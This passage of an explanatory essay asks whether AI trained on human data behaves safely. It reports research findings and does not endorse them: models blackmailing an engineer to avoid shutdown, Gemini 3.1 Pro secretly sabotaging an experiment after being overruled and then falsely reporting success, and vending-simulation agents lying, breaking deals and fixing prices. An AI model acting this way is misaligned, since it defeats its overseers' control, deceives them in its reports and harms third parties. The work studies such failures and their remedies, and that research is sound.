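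In the same discussion, Cohen suggested ways to limit the problem. The operators could give the imitators only tasks that people can do, and keep control by offering them good incentives. Cohen thought a copy would have to be very unlike a person to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. Cohen also pointed out that a program which only checks videos for suspicious activity doesn't need to predict what people would do if put in charge of espionage. This helps if the operators restrict the imitators to ordinary work, because checking videos, unlike running a spy agency, stays fairly close to conditions in which we know people well.

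### Rivals for scarce resources

People can also do terrible things in ordinary circumstances, without unusual power or values. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay discussed earlier, argue that competition for scarce resources can drive even rational parties to dangerous behaviour, from petty crime to global war. They expect humans and AI systems to compete in the same way. Each side would have some reasons to cooperate and some to dominate the other by force, and its choice would depend partly on what it expected the other side to do.

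A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose each side gets 10 if both stay peaceful and 2 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If an AI thinks people will stay peaceful with probability q, then staying peaceful is worth 10q to it on average, and attacking is worth 6q + 2(1 − q). Peace is better only if q is above one-third. So an AI that would much rather live in peace should still attack if it is more than two-thirds sure that people are about to. People face the same calculation, and each side's preparations for defence may make the other more suspicious. Making the AI more human-like would not change these payoffs.

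As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems some basic legal rights, including the right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. In the game, such rights might raise the value of peace, or give each side more reason to expect it. The proposal depends on courts still being able to enforce a judgment against an AI, which may not be true if AI systems become much more powerful than people. The argument as a whole also depends on AI systems having aims of their own that require resources, which is more plausible for an agent running a business than for a program that only predicts text.

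### The average person, the treasurer and the unwatched treasurer

"Human-typical" could refer to the behaviour of the average person, of people in a given role, or of people who hold unusual power, and these can differ a great deal. If a small charity replaces its treasurer with an imitation-trained model, gives the model access to $2 million, and stops checking the accounts, "human-typical" could mean how the average person behaves, how treasurers behave, or how people behave when they control money that nobody checks.

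The average person has never controlled an account like this. Even if we know how often people return a lost wallet, we can't infer much about what they would do with $2 million and no supervision. Also, if five people in 100 would steal the money, a model that always does what most people would do would never steal it, but a perfect imitator, which reproduces the whole range of human behaviour, would steal it about 5% of the time.

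Treasurers seem a better standard. They have handled such accounts, and charities presumably try to choose honest ones. But many of them work with auditors and need a second signature for large payments. For example, a group of 1,000 treasurers might include 200 who would steal if their chance of getting caught fell below 10%. If audits keep that chance at 50%, none of them steals, and a model trained on the group's behaviour has only examples of honest conduct.

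Then the charity stops the audits. A model that has learned to do what treasurers were seen doing stays honest, but one that has learned what those treasurers would do without audits steals a fifth of the time. The second model is the more faithful copy, and the training data fit both equally well. The charity could avoid this problem by keeping the audits, so that the model works under the same conditions as the people it learned from.

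The model is in the same position as a treasurer whom nobody supervises. *Why Be Moral?*, a chapter of an ethics textbook, includes part of what is probably the oldest argument about such people, the story of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*. Gyges is a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the throne. Plato's character Glaucon tells the story to argue that a just person with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one. He offers no evidence, and Socrates spends much of the *Republic* arguing that justice is worth having for its own sake.

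Evidence about unwatched treasurers would be hard to collect. Those who steal successfully leave few traces, and people who seek unsupervised positions may be less honest than those who don't. We therefore know least about the standard that best fits the model's position. Calling the model safe because most people are honest relies on evidence about average people, who have never had the power the model would be given.

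### Safe motives that are not human-like

So far, both sides have assumed that a model's resemblance to people matters a great deal to its safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith summarises the book as arguing that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. Such a system's ideal world, on this argument, would contain almost nothing that people value. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so building one would be a catastrophe.

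Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it did so by giving them other desires, such as the desire for sex, and condoms let people satisfy that desire without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect at least one of an AI's many drives to be open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always help satisfy it. They think a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have so many more options. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares writes that developers want AI systems that can steer the future towards narrow targets, such as a cure for cancer, and he expects systems powerful enough to endanger the world to behave as if they care about outcomes.

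Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives of future AI systems will be strange, but doesn't think catastrophe follows. He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whatever their aim. A machine that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would therefore have human-like motives. It matters more whether an AI follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, which it might do reliably for reasons that no human has ever had.

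Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If honesty would have kept the AI safe, schmonesty may too, provided the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Where they disagree, the AI might behave oddly without causing a catastrophe. Similarly, some altered pictures fool image classifiers but not people, yet the classifiers still recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs well enough to be useful. Carlsmith thinks recognising a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat than like drawing the most catlike picture possible, where small errors in the concept would matter much more.

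Human-like motives can also be unsafe. Carlsmith accepts that a powerful system with slightly wrong long-term goals could leave the world nearly worthless if it pursued them hard enough, and the flaw in those goals might be a human one. Even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would have a reason to take over, to make sure they were achieved. Similarly, a treasurer at the charity who cares deeply about poor people might steal the $2 million and give it to a better charity, so a model with a stranger motive that ruled out theft would be safer in that job.

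But such a motive has to hold up under pressure. An AI that has a rule against lying but is strongly motivated to reach a goal may look for a way to seize power without lying, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that gives the rule too little weight will break it when enough is at stake, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith regards both as real problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the project of building obedient AI with imperfect values is doomed.

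One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that an AI that cared only about reward would behave well until it could escape control, like the treasurers who stay honest because of the audits, so its good behaviour before then would not be surprising. Carlsmith is very worried about AI systems that behave well in tests to mislead the testers. Part of the proposed answer is to limit the harmful options open to an AI, and to test each more capable version thoroughly before it has any such options. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and thinks developers should try very hard not to bet on superintelligent systems that have them.

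## How models take up harmful conduct from human data

The developers of a language model mostly take its examples of human conduct from whatever people have written, without vetting the writers. People don't write about everything they do in proportion to how often they do it.

Suppose a town has 1,000 bookkeepers, ten of whom steal from their employers. Each thief's case produces 30 pages of news stories, court records and perhaps a confession, while each honest career produces one page. Thieves then make up 1% of the bookkeepers but fill 23% of the pages (300 out of 1,290). Novels add fictional thieves to the total. Honest conduct produces much less text, because someone who discovers a colleague's secret and keeps it rarely writes about it.

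A model that predicts text well adjusts the probability of harmful conduct to the context, rather than applying the average rate in its training data everywhere. It should give theft a very low probability halfway through a routine payroll email, and a high one in a story that opens with a bookkeeper alone in the office at midnight, with gambling debts and the key to the safe.

### What sort of character would say this?

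According to the persona selection model, post-training refines one character (the Assistant) out of many. Marks and colleagues derive from this a rule for predicting what training will do. If a training example has the Assistant answer x with y, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in ways unrelated to the example.

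For example, suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a saboteur. It is then trained on examples in which the Assistant puts a security flaw in code for a user who wanted ordinary help. Say a saboteur would do this half the time, and a conscientious programmer would do it by accident 5% of the time. Each example makes the saboteur ten times more likely relative to the programmer. After three examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the saboteur. But if the user asks for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class about security, both characters would supply it, so the odds wouldn't change.

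Several odd results fit the rule. In one experiment described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training had included no examples of it doing so. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. It is hard to see how its training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is a stock goal of dangerous AI systems in writing about AI.

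Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, named after a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, the underlying network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character but has no aims. There are also possibilities in between. A model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics might learn to simulate a character who knows and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case an inspector searching for a lying character wouldn't find one.

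One of their experiments is evidence against the pure operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message offering it either a dice problem or a request to help poison a city's water, depending on a coin flip. The model had to continue the user's message, not write the Assistant's reply. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A predictor with no preference between the outcomes would have no reason to favour heads, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's replies.

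The internal evidence may also look stronger than it is. Researchers mostly study the parts of a network that they can interpret, and these may disproportionately be parts that survive from pre-training. Marks and colleagues found their model no less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it plausible that further expansion will make the model less useful.

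### From insecure code to villains

The best-known evidence that wrongdoing comes as part of a character is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model in one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Its response to a request for philosophical thoughts included a proposal that AI should enslave humanity.

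*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues also ran. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code for an educational purpose. The educational control is more informative because the model still learned to write flawed code. If flawed code alone were the cause, both insecure datasets should have had the same effect. The persona selection model predicts the difference, since a teacher and a saboteur may write the same code for different reasons.

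The calculation above is too simple, though. It implies that 6,000 examples would make the saboteur a near certainty, yet about 80% of the model's answers to the unrelated questions were not misaligned. Marks and colleagues also think that treating fine-tuning purely as this sort of update goes somewhat too far. The change of character can also vary by topic. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The version trained on bad career advice gave such answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which resemble requests for advice, and less often to questions about the model's worldview. Some of the effect may therefore be an ordinary spread from one topic to similar ones.

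In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the bad character inside the network. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance could have the same effect as training on insecure code. When a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed.

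The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their bad answers. In ordinary text, the feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable people. Examples included a record of two captured wartime airmen overheard joking about firing at mansions on a mountainside, and a satirical history that praised Texas for patriotically reintroducing slavery. In chat logs, it responded to users who wanted the assistant to play someone without morals, such as a career counsellor who disregards the law. Several of the other influential features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. A model that recommends robbing a bank may therefore be drawing on satire as well as on the words of immoral people.

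This seems to trace the misconduct back to human writing. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on flawed answers written by people, the effect was small and inconsistent, and the toxic persona feature barely activated.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on sound advice about the same subjects never raised the figure above 0.5%. They then found 23 features that could cause misalignment and ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated those features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, stories of domination and vigilante violence, and many opinionated blogs.

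Next they fine-tuned models on these pages, tidied up and presented as the Assistant's answers. The most misaligned of these models gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and was incoherent about a third of the time. But the effect was larger when GPT-4o-mini used the same pages as inspiration for new questions and answers. After training on those, Google's Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and stayed mostly coherent, compared with 4.0% misaligned answers when the inspiration was random pages.

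Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model learns the bad character in pre-training, and that fine-tuning attaches it to the Assistant. On this interpretation, another page about a villain adds little, because the model has already learned many such characters, while examples of the Assistant answering like a villain have more effect. The experiment doesn't settle whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. The team also had to use a public collection of web pages as a stand-in for the four models' training data, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that data contains.

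Misalignment learned in training can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

### The engineer's affair

Models can also behave harmfully without being trained on bad answers or asked to do anything wrong. In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails at a fictional company. Simon Willison's post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of the emails, which implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

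Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended this test to 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Benjamin Wright, a co-author, told VentureBeat that the name refers to models that "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". The models often described these choices openly in their reasoning. In an example from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model writes that its goal is to serve American interests, that a shutdown would prevent this, and that the affair gives it leverage. It then proceeds with blackmail, which it calls "an ethical gray area".

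Blackmail is a familiar tactic, but it is less clear why the models chose it. The goal plainly matters, since the model's reasoning goes directly from its goal to the threat. The set-up matters too, because the emails supply a motive, a victim, a secret and a deadline, which real inboxes seldom contain together. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

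The scenario's story-like plot also gives copying a larger role in the model's behavior. In fiction, an affair mentioned at the start usually matters later, so a model that treats the emails as the opening of a thriller will predict that the secret comes out and that the AI character uses it. The 96% blackmail rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The result is still a concern, because among millions of real tasks, a few will happen to look like the start of a thriller.

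Kutasov and colleagues report some direct evidence that character affects conduct. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the goal, opportunity and tactic were the same. The model had apparently learned to predict worse conduct from AIs in general than from the Assistant that its safety training had shaped. However, the rate of misbehavior was also quite high under the name Claude.

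Later Claude models do far better on the original test. According to Anthropic's own summary, none since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. But the test is now famous, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than a good score on a new test. Developers had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the model is a research agent at an AI company. The model has objected on welfare grounds to an experiment that will remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The project lead overrules it and restricts its right to post in the team's discussion channel. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. Gemini found a place where the program would load a substitute file without checking it,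 and put a file full of zeros there. The experiment ran for three hours and removed nothing. Gemini reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked very specific questions.

Unlike the blackmailer, this agent faced no threat to itself. It behaved like another familiar character, the person who sabotages a project on principle and then covers it up. Some overruled employees have probably always done this. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, though many of them interfered without permission and told the team.

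Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, partly because they refined the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 simply obeyed when a founder asked it to delete the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder's own account, although it later refused to help fake the board's approval.

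### Running a vending machine for profit

A model running a business has more commonplace incentives to misbehave. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The aim is to end the year with as much money as possible. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

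In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. It lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds, according to Inc. Its price-fixing cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reported. The model also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

Later models did not steadily improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors and had largely stopped using deception, but also earned less. The later Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor that didn't exist. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in other business simulations the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

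In a run that summer, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182. It invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one of those rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

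People have used all of these tactics for centuries, and a model could have read about any of them, but that doesn't prove that it copied them. A bargaining program trained on no text could discover by trial and error that mentioning a lower bid brings the price down. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This falsehood gained the model nothing, so copying is the obvious explanation. The invented quote, by contrast, could have come from copying or from trial and error, because people say such things and saying them makes money.

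The simulation rewards dishonesty. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, while the model that broke the most agreements set the earnings record. But the reward can't fully explain the lying, since Opus 4.8 had the same goal and mostly didn't lie. Something in how developers trained each model must also matter, and Andon Labs' results don't show what.

The models also apparently recognized that they were in a simulation. People who bluff at poker may be honest with their customers, and a model might likewise behave differently in a simulation than in a real business. TechRepublic is right that the Opus 5 result doesn't prove what the model would do in a live business. Andon Labs has some means of finding out. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, it had by then installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with AI agents making all the business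 decisions.

### Training on what sells

The vending-machine models had formed their habits before they were tested. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition during training could make a model more deceptive. (Moloch here stands for competition that pushes everyone into doing what nobody wants.) They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, real product descriptions from Amazon. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. In two parallel experiments, the models wrote campaign messages for voters and social media posts about news stories.

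Training made Llama's pitches more persuasive to simulated customers. In 925 human judgements, pitches from the model trained by the second method also beat the original model's 56% of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou correctly describe this as a 14% increase, but it amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. A company that sent out a million pitches would still mislead about 3,200 more customers. Their summary pairs the 14% increase with a 6.3% gain in sales, although their detailed results show that the two figures come from different training methods.

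Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the second method, while in Llama's it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Both models' campaign messages became more populist and less accurate.

Human advertisers and politicians use these methods too. The models used deception despite instructions to stay truthful. Customers' preferences seem to have selected for deception that the models already produced occasionally. As with best-of-N sampling, discussed earlier, the effect of selection is limited, since choosing the better of two drafts can at most double the share of drafts with a given fault. A model that perfectly copied the winners would stay below twice its original rate, and both models in the sales experiment stayed below that limit.

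Qwen's social media posts exceeded that ceiling of 3.32%. With about 1,000 test articles, the excess is roughly 7 posts for one training method and 15 for the other, so it may partly be chance. We would also see this excess if training on a few inflated stories had made the model more like a writer who inflates stories.

Profit doesn't explain everything here either. With the first training method, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the original model improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The simulated customers also couldn't check claims or return products, so exaggeration was less risky for the seller than it might be in a real market.

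### Changing what models read about AI

If misconduct comes partly from characters in the training text, developers should be able to reduce it by changing the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text after the researchers removed about 9% of the documents, to filter out most discussion of AI and unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

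The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a typical dilemma, the model had to say whether it would secretly make its successor loyal to the model's values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

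| What the model read about AI | Questions matching the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options gives 50%. The model trained on ordinary text was already close to that, and the extra bad examples brought it to 50%, at least on the questions they matched. This is weak evidence that stories about evil machines make models evil. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, because 9% and 6% are far below chance and the improvement carried over to questions the documents didn't cover.

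The filter targeted text about AI and other non-humans, so the filtered model's training data could still include many accounts of human fraud and blackmail. The model nevertheless made fewer misaligned choices as an AI assistant. Information about human wrongdoing may affect a model's conduct less than the behavior it has learned to associate with the kind of character it is playing.

The advantage of good examples survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, after post-training, the model with the extra bad examples also behaved better than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of a behaviour may make it easier to unlearn. However, their good examples did not protect models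 against emergent misalignment, and choosing between two answers in a quiz is very different from running a company's email.

Kutasov and colleagues re-examined the blackmail using Anthropic's larger models. They considered three explanations: training for good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by mistake; training for other skills might have generalised to misconduct; or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model acted as pre-training had taught it an AI would act in such a story. They now think the gap was largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test had the model use email and other tools.

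The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests that included blackmail. When the examples also had the AI explain its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the AI in them faced no temptation itself and only gave thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas.

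In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about admirable AI characters. Few if any of the stories were about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Misconduct also declined during reinforcement learning in a comparison model that wasn't trained on the documents, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's rewards had taught the model to blackmail.

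The success of these remedies doesn't prove that science fiction caused the behavior, because better examples might have overridden a habit that came from somewhere else. But the pattern is hard to explain if the model had merely copied blackmail as a technique, or had worked out from its goal that blackmail would help. Stories about kind machines change what a model should expect an AI to do when it discovers an engineer's affair, but they don't make blackmail less effective or remove it from the model's knowledge.

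How far the change generalizes depends on the training. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test, hardly ever blackmailed. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

The paper prints the reasoning of a model that had trained on the advice conversations and then faced the engineer again. The model lists blackmail as its first option and notes that the evidence could destroy the engineer's marriage. It decides that using the evidence would be manipulative and unethical, considers three other ways to resist or delay the shutdown, and then complies.

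## The reply that familiar harms are easier to handle

Someone can accept that imitation-trained models will sometimes lie, cheat and blackmail, and still prefer them to machines that do harm in ways nobody has thought of. This view, the comparative safety claim, is that familiar harms are easier to anticipate, easier to detect and easier to defend against.

Suppose a thief emails a company's accounts department, poses as one of its suppliers and asks it to send future payments to a new bank account. A company that knows this trick can warn its staff in advance, use software to flag every email that mentions a change of bank details, and require staff to phone the supplier, on a number already in its files, before they change anything. The phone call prevents the theft even if nobody suspected the email.

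One of these precautions can fail while the others work. Staff who know the trick may still fall for a convincing email, and people lose billions of dollars a year to well-known kinds of fraud. But if nobody had ever imagined the trick, the company would have had no reason to take any of these precautions.

### Agents that plan in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the best reason to expect that we could anticipate and detect what a human-like AI will do. Their paper is about *language agents*, programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. In Smallville, a simulated town full of such agents, an agent called Sam Moore wakes up with the goal of running in a local election. He spends the day persuading people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances. Anyone who knew Sam's goal that morning could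 have guessed roughly how the day would go, just as we guess what our neighbours will do.

The stored sentences also make dangerous plans easier to detect, because an overseer can read a plan before the agent carries it out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a less capable AI could grade each plan for danger and block any that failed. They compare this to the law, where investigators uncover discrimination in hiring by asking employers to explain their decisions. Many other AI systems store no readable reasons. Such a system is hard to predict, and it might defeat people in a conflict by using what the paper calls "unfamiliar policies", like AlphaGo's move 37.

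To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into steps, and each probability in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

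| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With language agents, large effect | With language agents, modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than similar ones that might | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
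| All of the above | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

These reductions are Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimates, not experimental results. They judged that language agents make two of the steps "very substantially" less likely and another "moderately" less likely, then tried two ways of turning those words into numbers. The 200-fold improvement in the third column is 10 × 2 × 10. They offer both results, 0.05% and 1.9%, as illustrations, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the numbers chosen.

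The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside at the start. Readable plans help much less in those cases, because someone who orders an agent to do harm has no reason to stop it after reading its plan.

Some of the paper's reasoning is out of date. It argues that the language model inside an agent probably could not secretly pursue goals of its own, partly because nobody tells the model that its words are steering an agent. Developers now train models specifically to work as agents, and some of those models write about whether they are being tested. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the simulated experiment described earlier, it wrote down its reasons, and anyone who read them would have caught the sabotage.

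At the end of the paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider situations unfamiliar to people. They imagine a language agent running a submersible that mines the seabed, out of contact with its overseers. The agent comes across an unknown form of intelligent life, which the mining is harming. They think the agent could reason about the creatures well enough by describing them as something like a "new lifeform". They admit a real danger that it would carry on mining, but reply that a person might do the same. They also expect that its reasoning would still make sense to us.

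That is a reasonable defence of the comparative claim, but even on that defence an understandable agent may behave badly. Somebody also has to read the agent's reasoning in time. Nobody can do that for an AI controlling a submersible that is out of contact, so unless the automatic monitoring the paper recommends worked well on its own, people would understand the harm only afterwards.

### Learning from repeated disasters

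The best reason to expect good defences against familiar harms comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which says that trial and error shaped how we cope with dangers people have met many times, including hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and wars. A car accident kills few people, so a society can have thousands of them and gradually learn to build safer cars and roads. An existential disaster, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, has never happened and would allow no second attempt. Bostrom therefore warns that we can't necessarily rely on the institutions and habits we developed for other dangers.

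This argument applies only to harms that a society has repeatedly survived, not to every harm that people have described. Writers have described all-out nuclear war in great detail, but nobody has practised recovering from one. An imitation-trained model could learn about both card fraud and nuclear war from the same texts, but only our defences against card fraud would have failed and been repaired many times.

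People may anticipate a harm and still not defend against it. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. With a good forecast, each side still had reasons to keep building weapons.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful about defence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay on AI's likely effects published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defines resilience as the capacity of a system "to withstand and adapt to harm".

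The main precedent for this reply is computer security. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, such as worms (programs that spread through networks), and these did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, making browsers and operating systems safer, testing their programs automatically and getting better at sending out fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. The automatic testing tools could find flaws on a scale that no person could match. Attackers could download them too, but defenders could make better use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems.

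Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a while attackers had an enormous advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Those attacks are familiar now because people suffered them when they were new. If familiar harms are easier to handle than new ones, that is partly because earlier victims were harmed while defenders were still learning.

Resilience also makes it matter less whether a harm is familiar. A hospital with good backups can restore its records whether a well-known computer virus or a new kind of attack destroyed them. Familiarity matters much more for a defence such as a vaccine, which scientists can usually make only after they have identified the disease. The claim that familiar harms are easier to handle is therefore strongest where protection depends on knowing exactly what the threat is.

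The later essay answers the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting the best models would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They would rather spend the effort on defences that work wherever a danger comes from. This is a good reason to build the defences, but it doesn't show that anyone will build them in time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that governments have done little and that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected.

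### A hundred harmful acts in ten million

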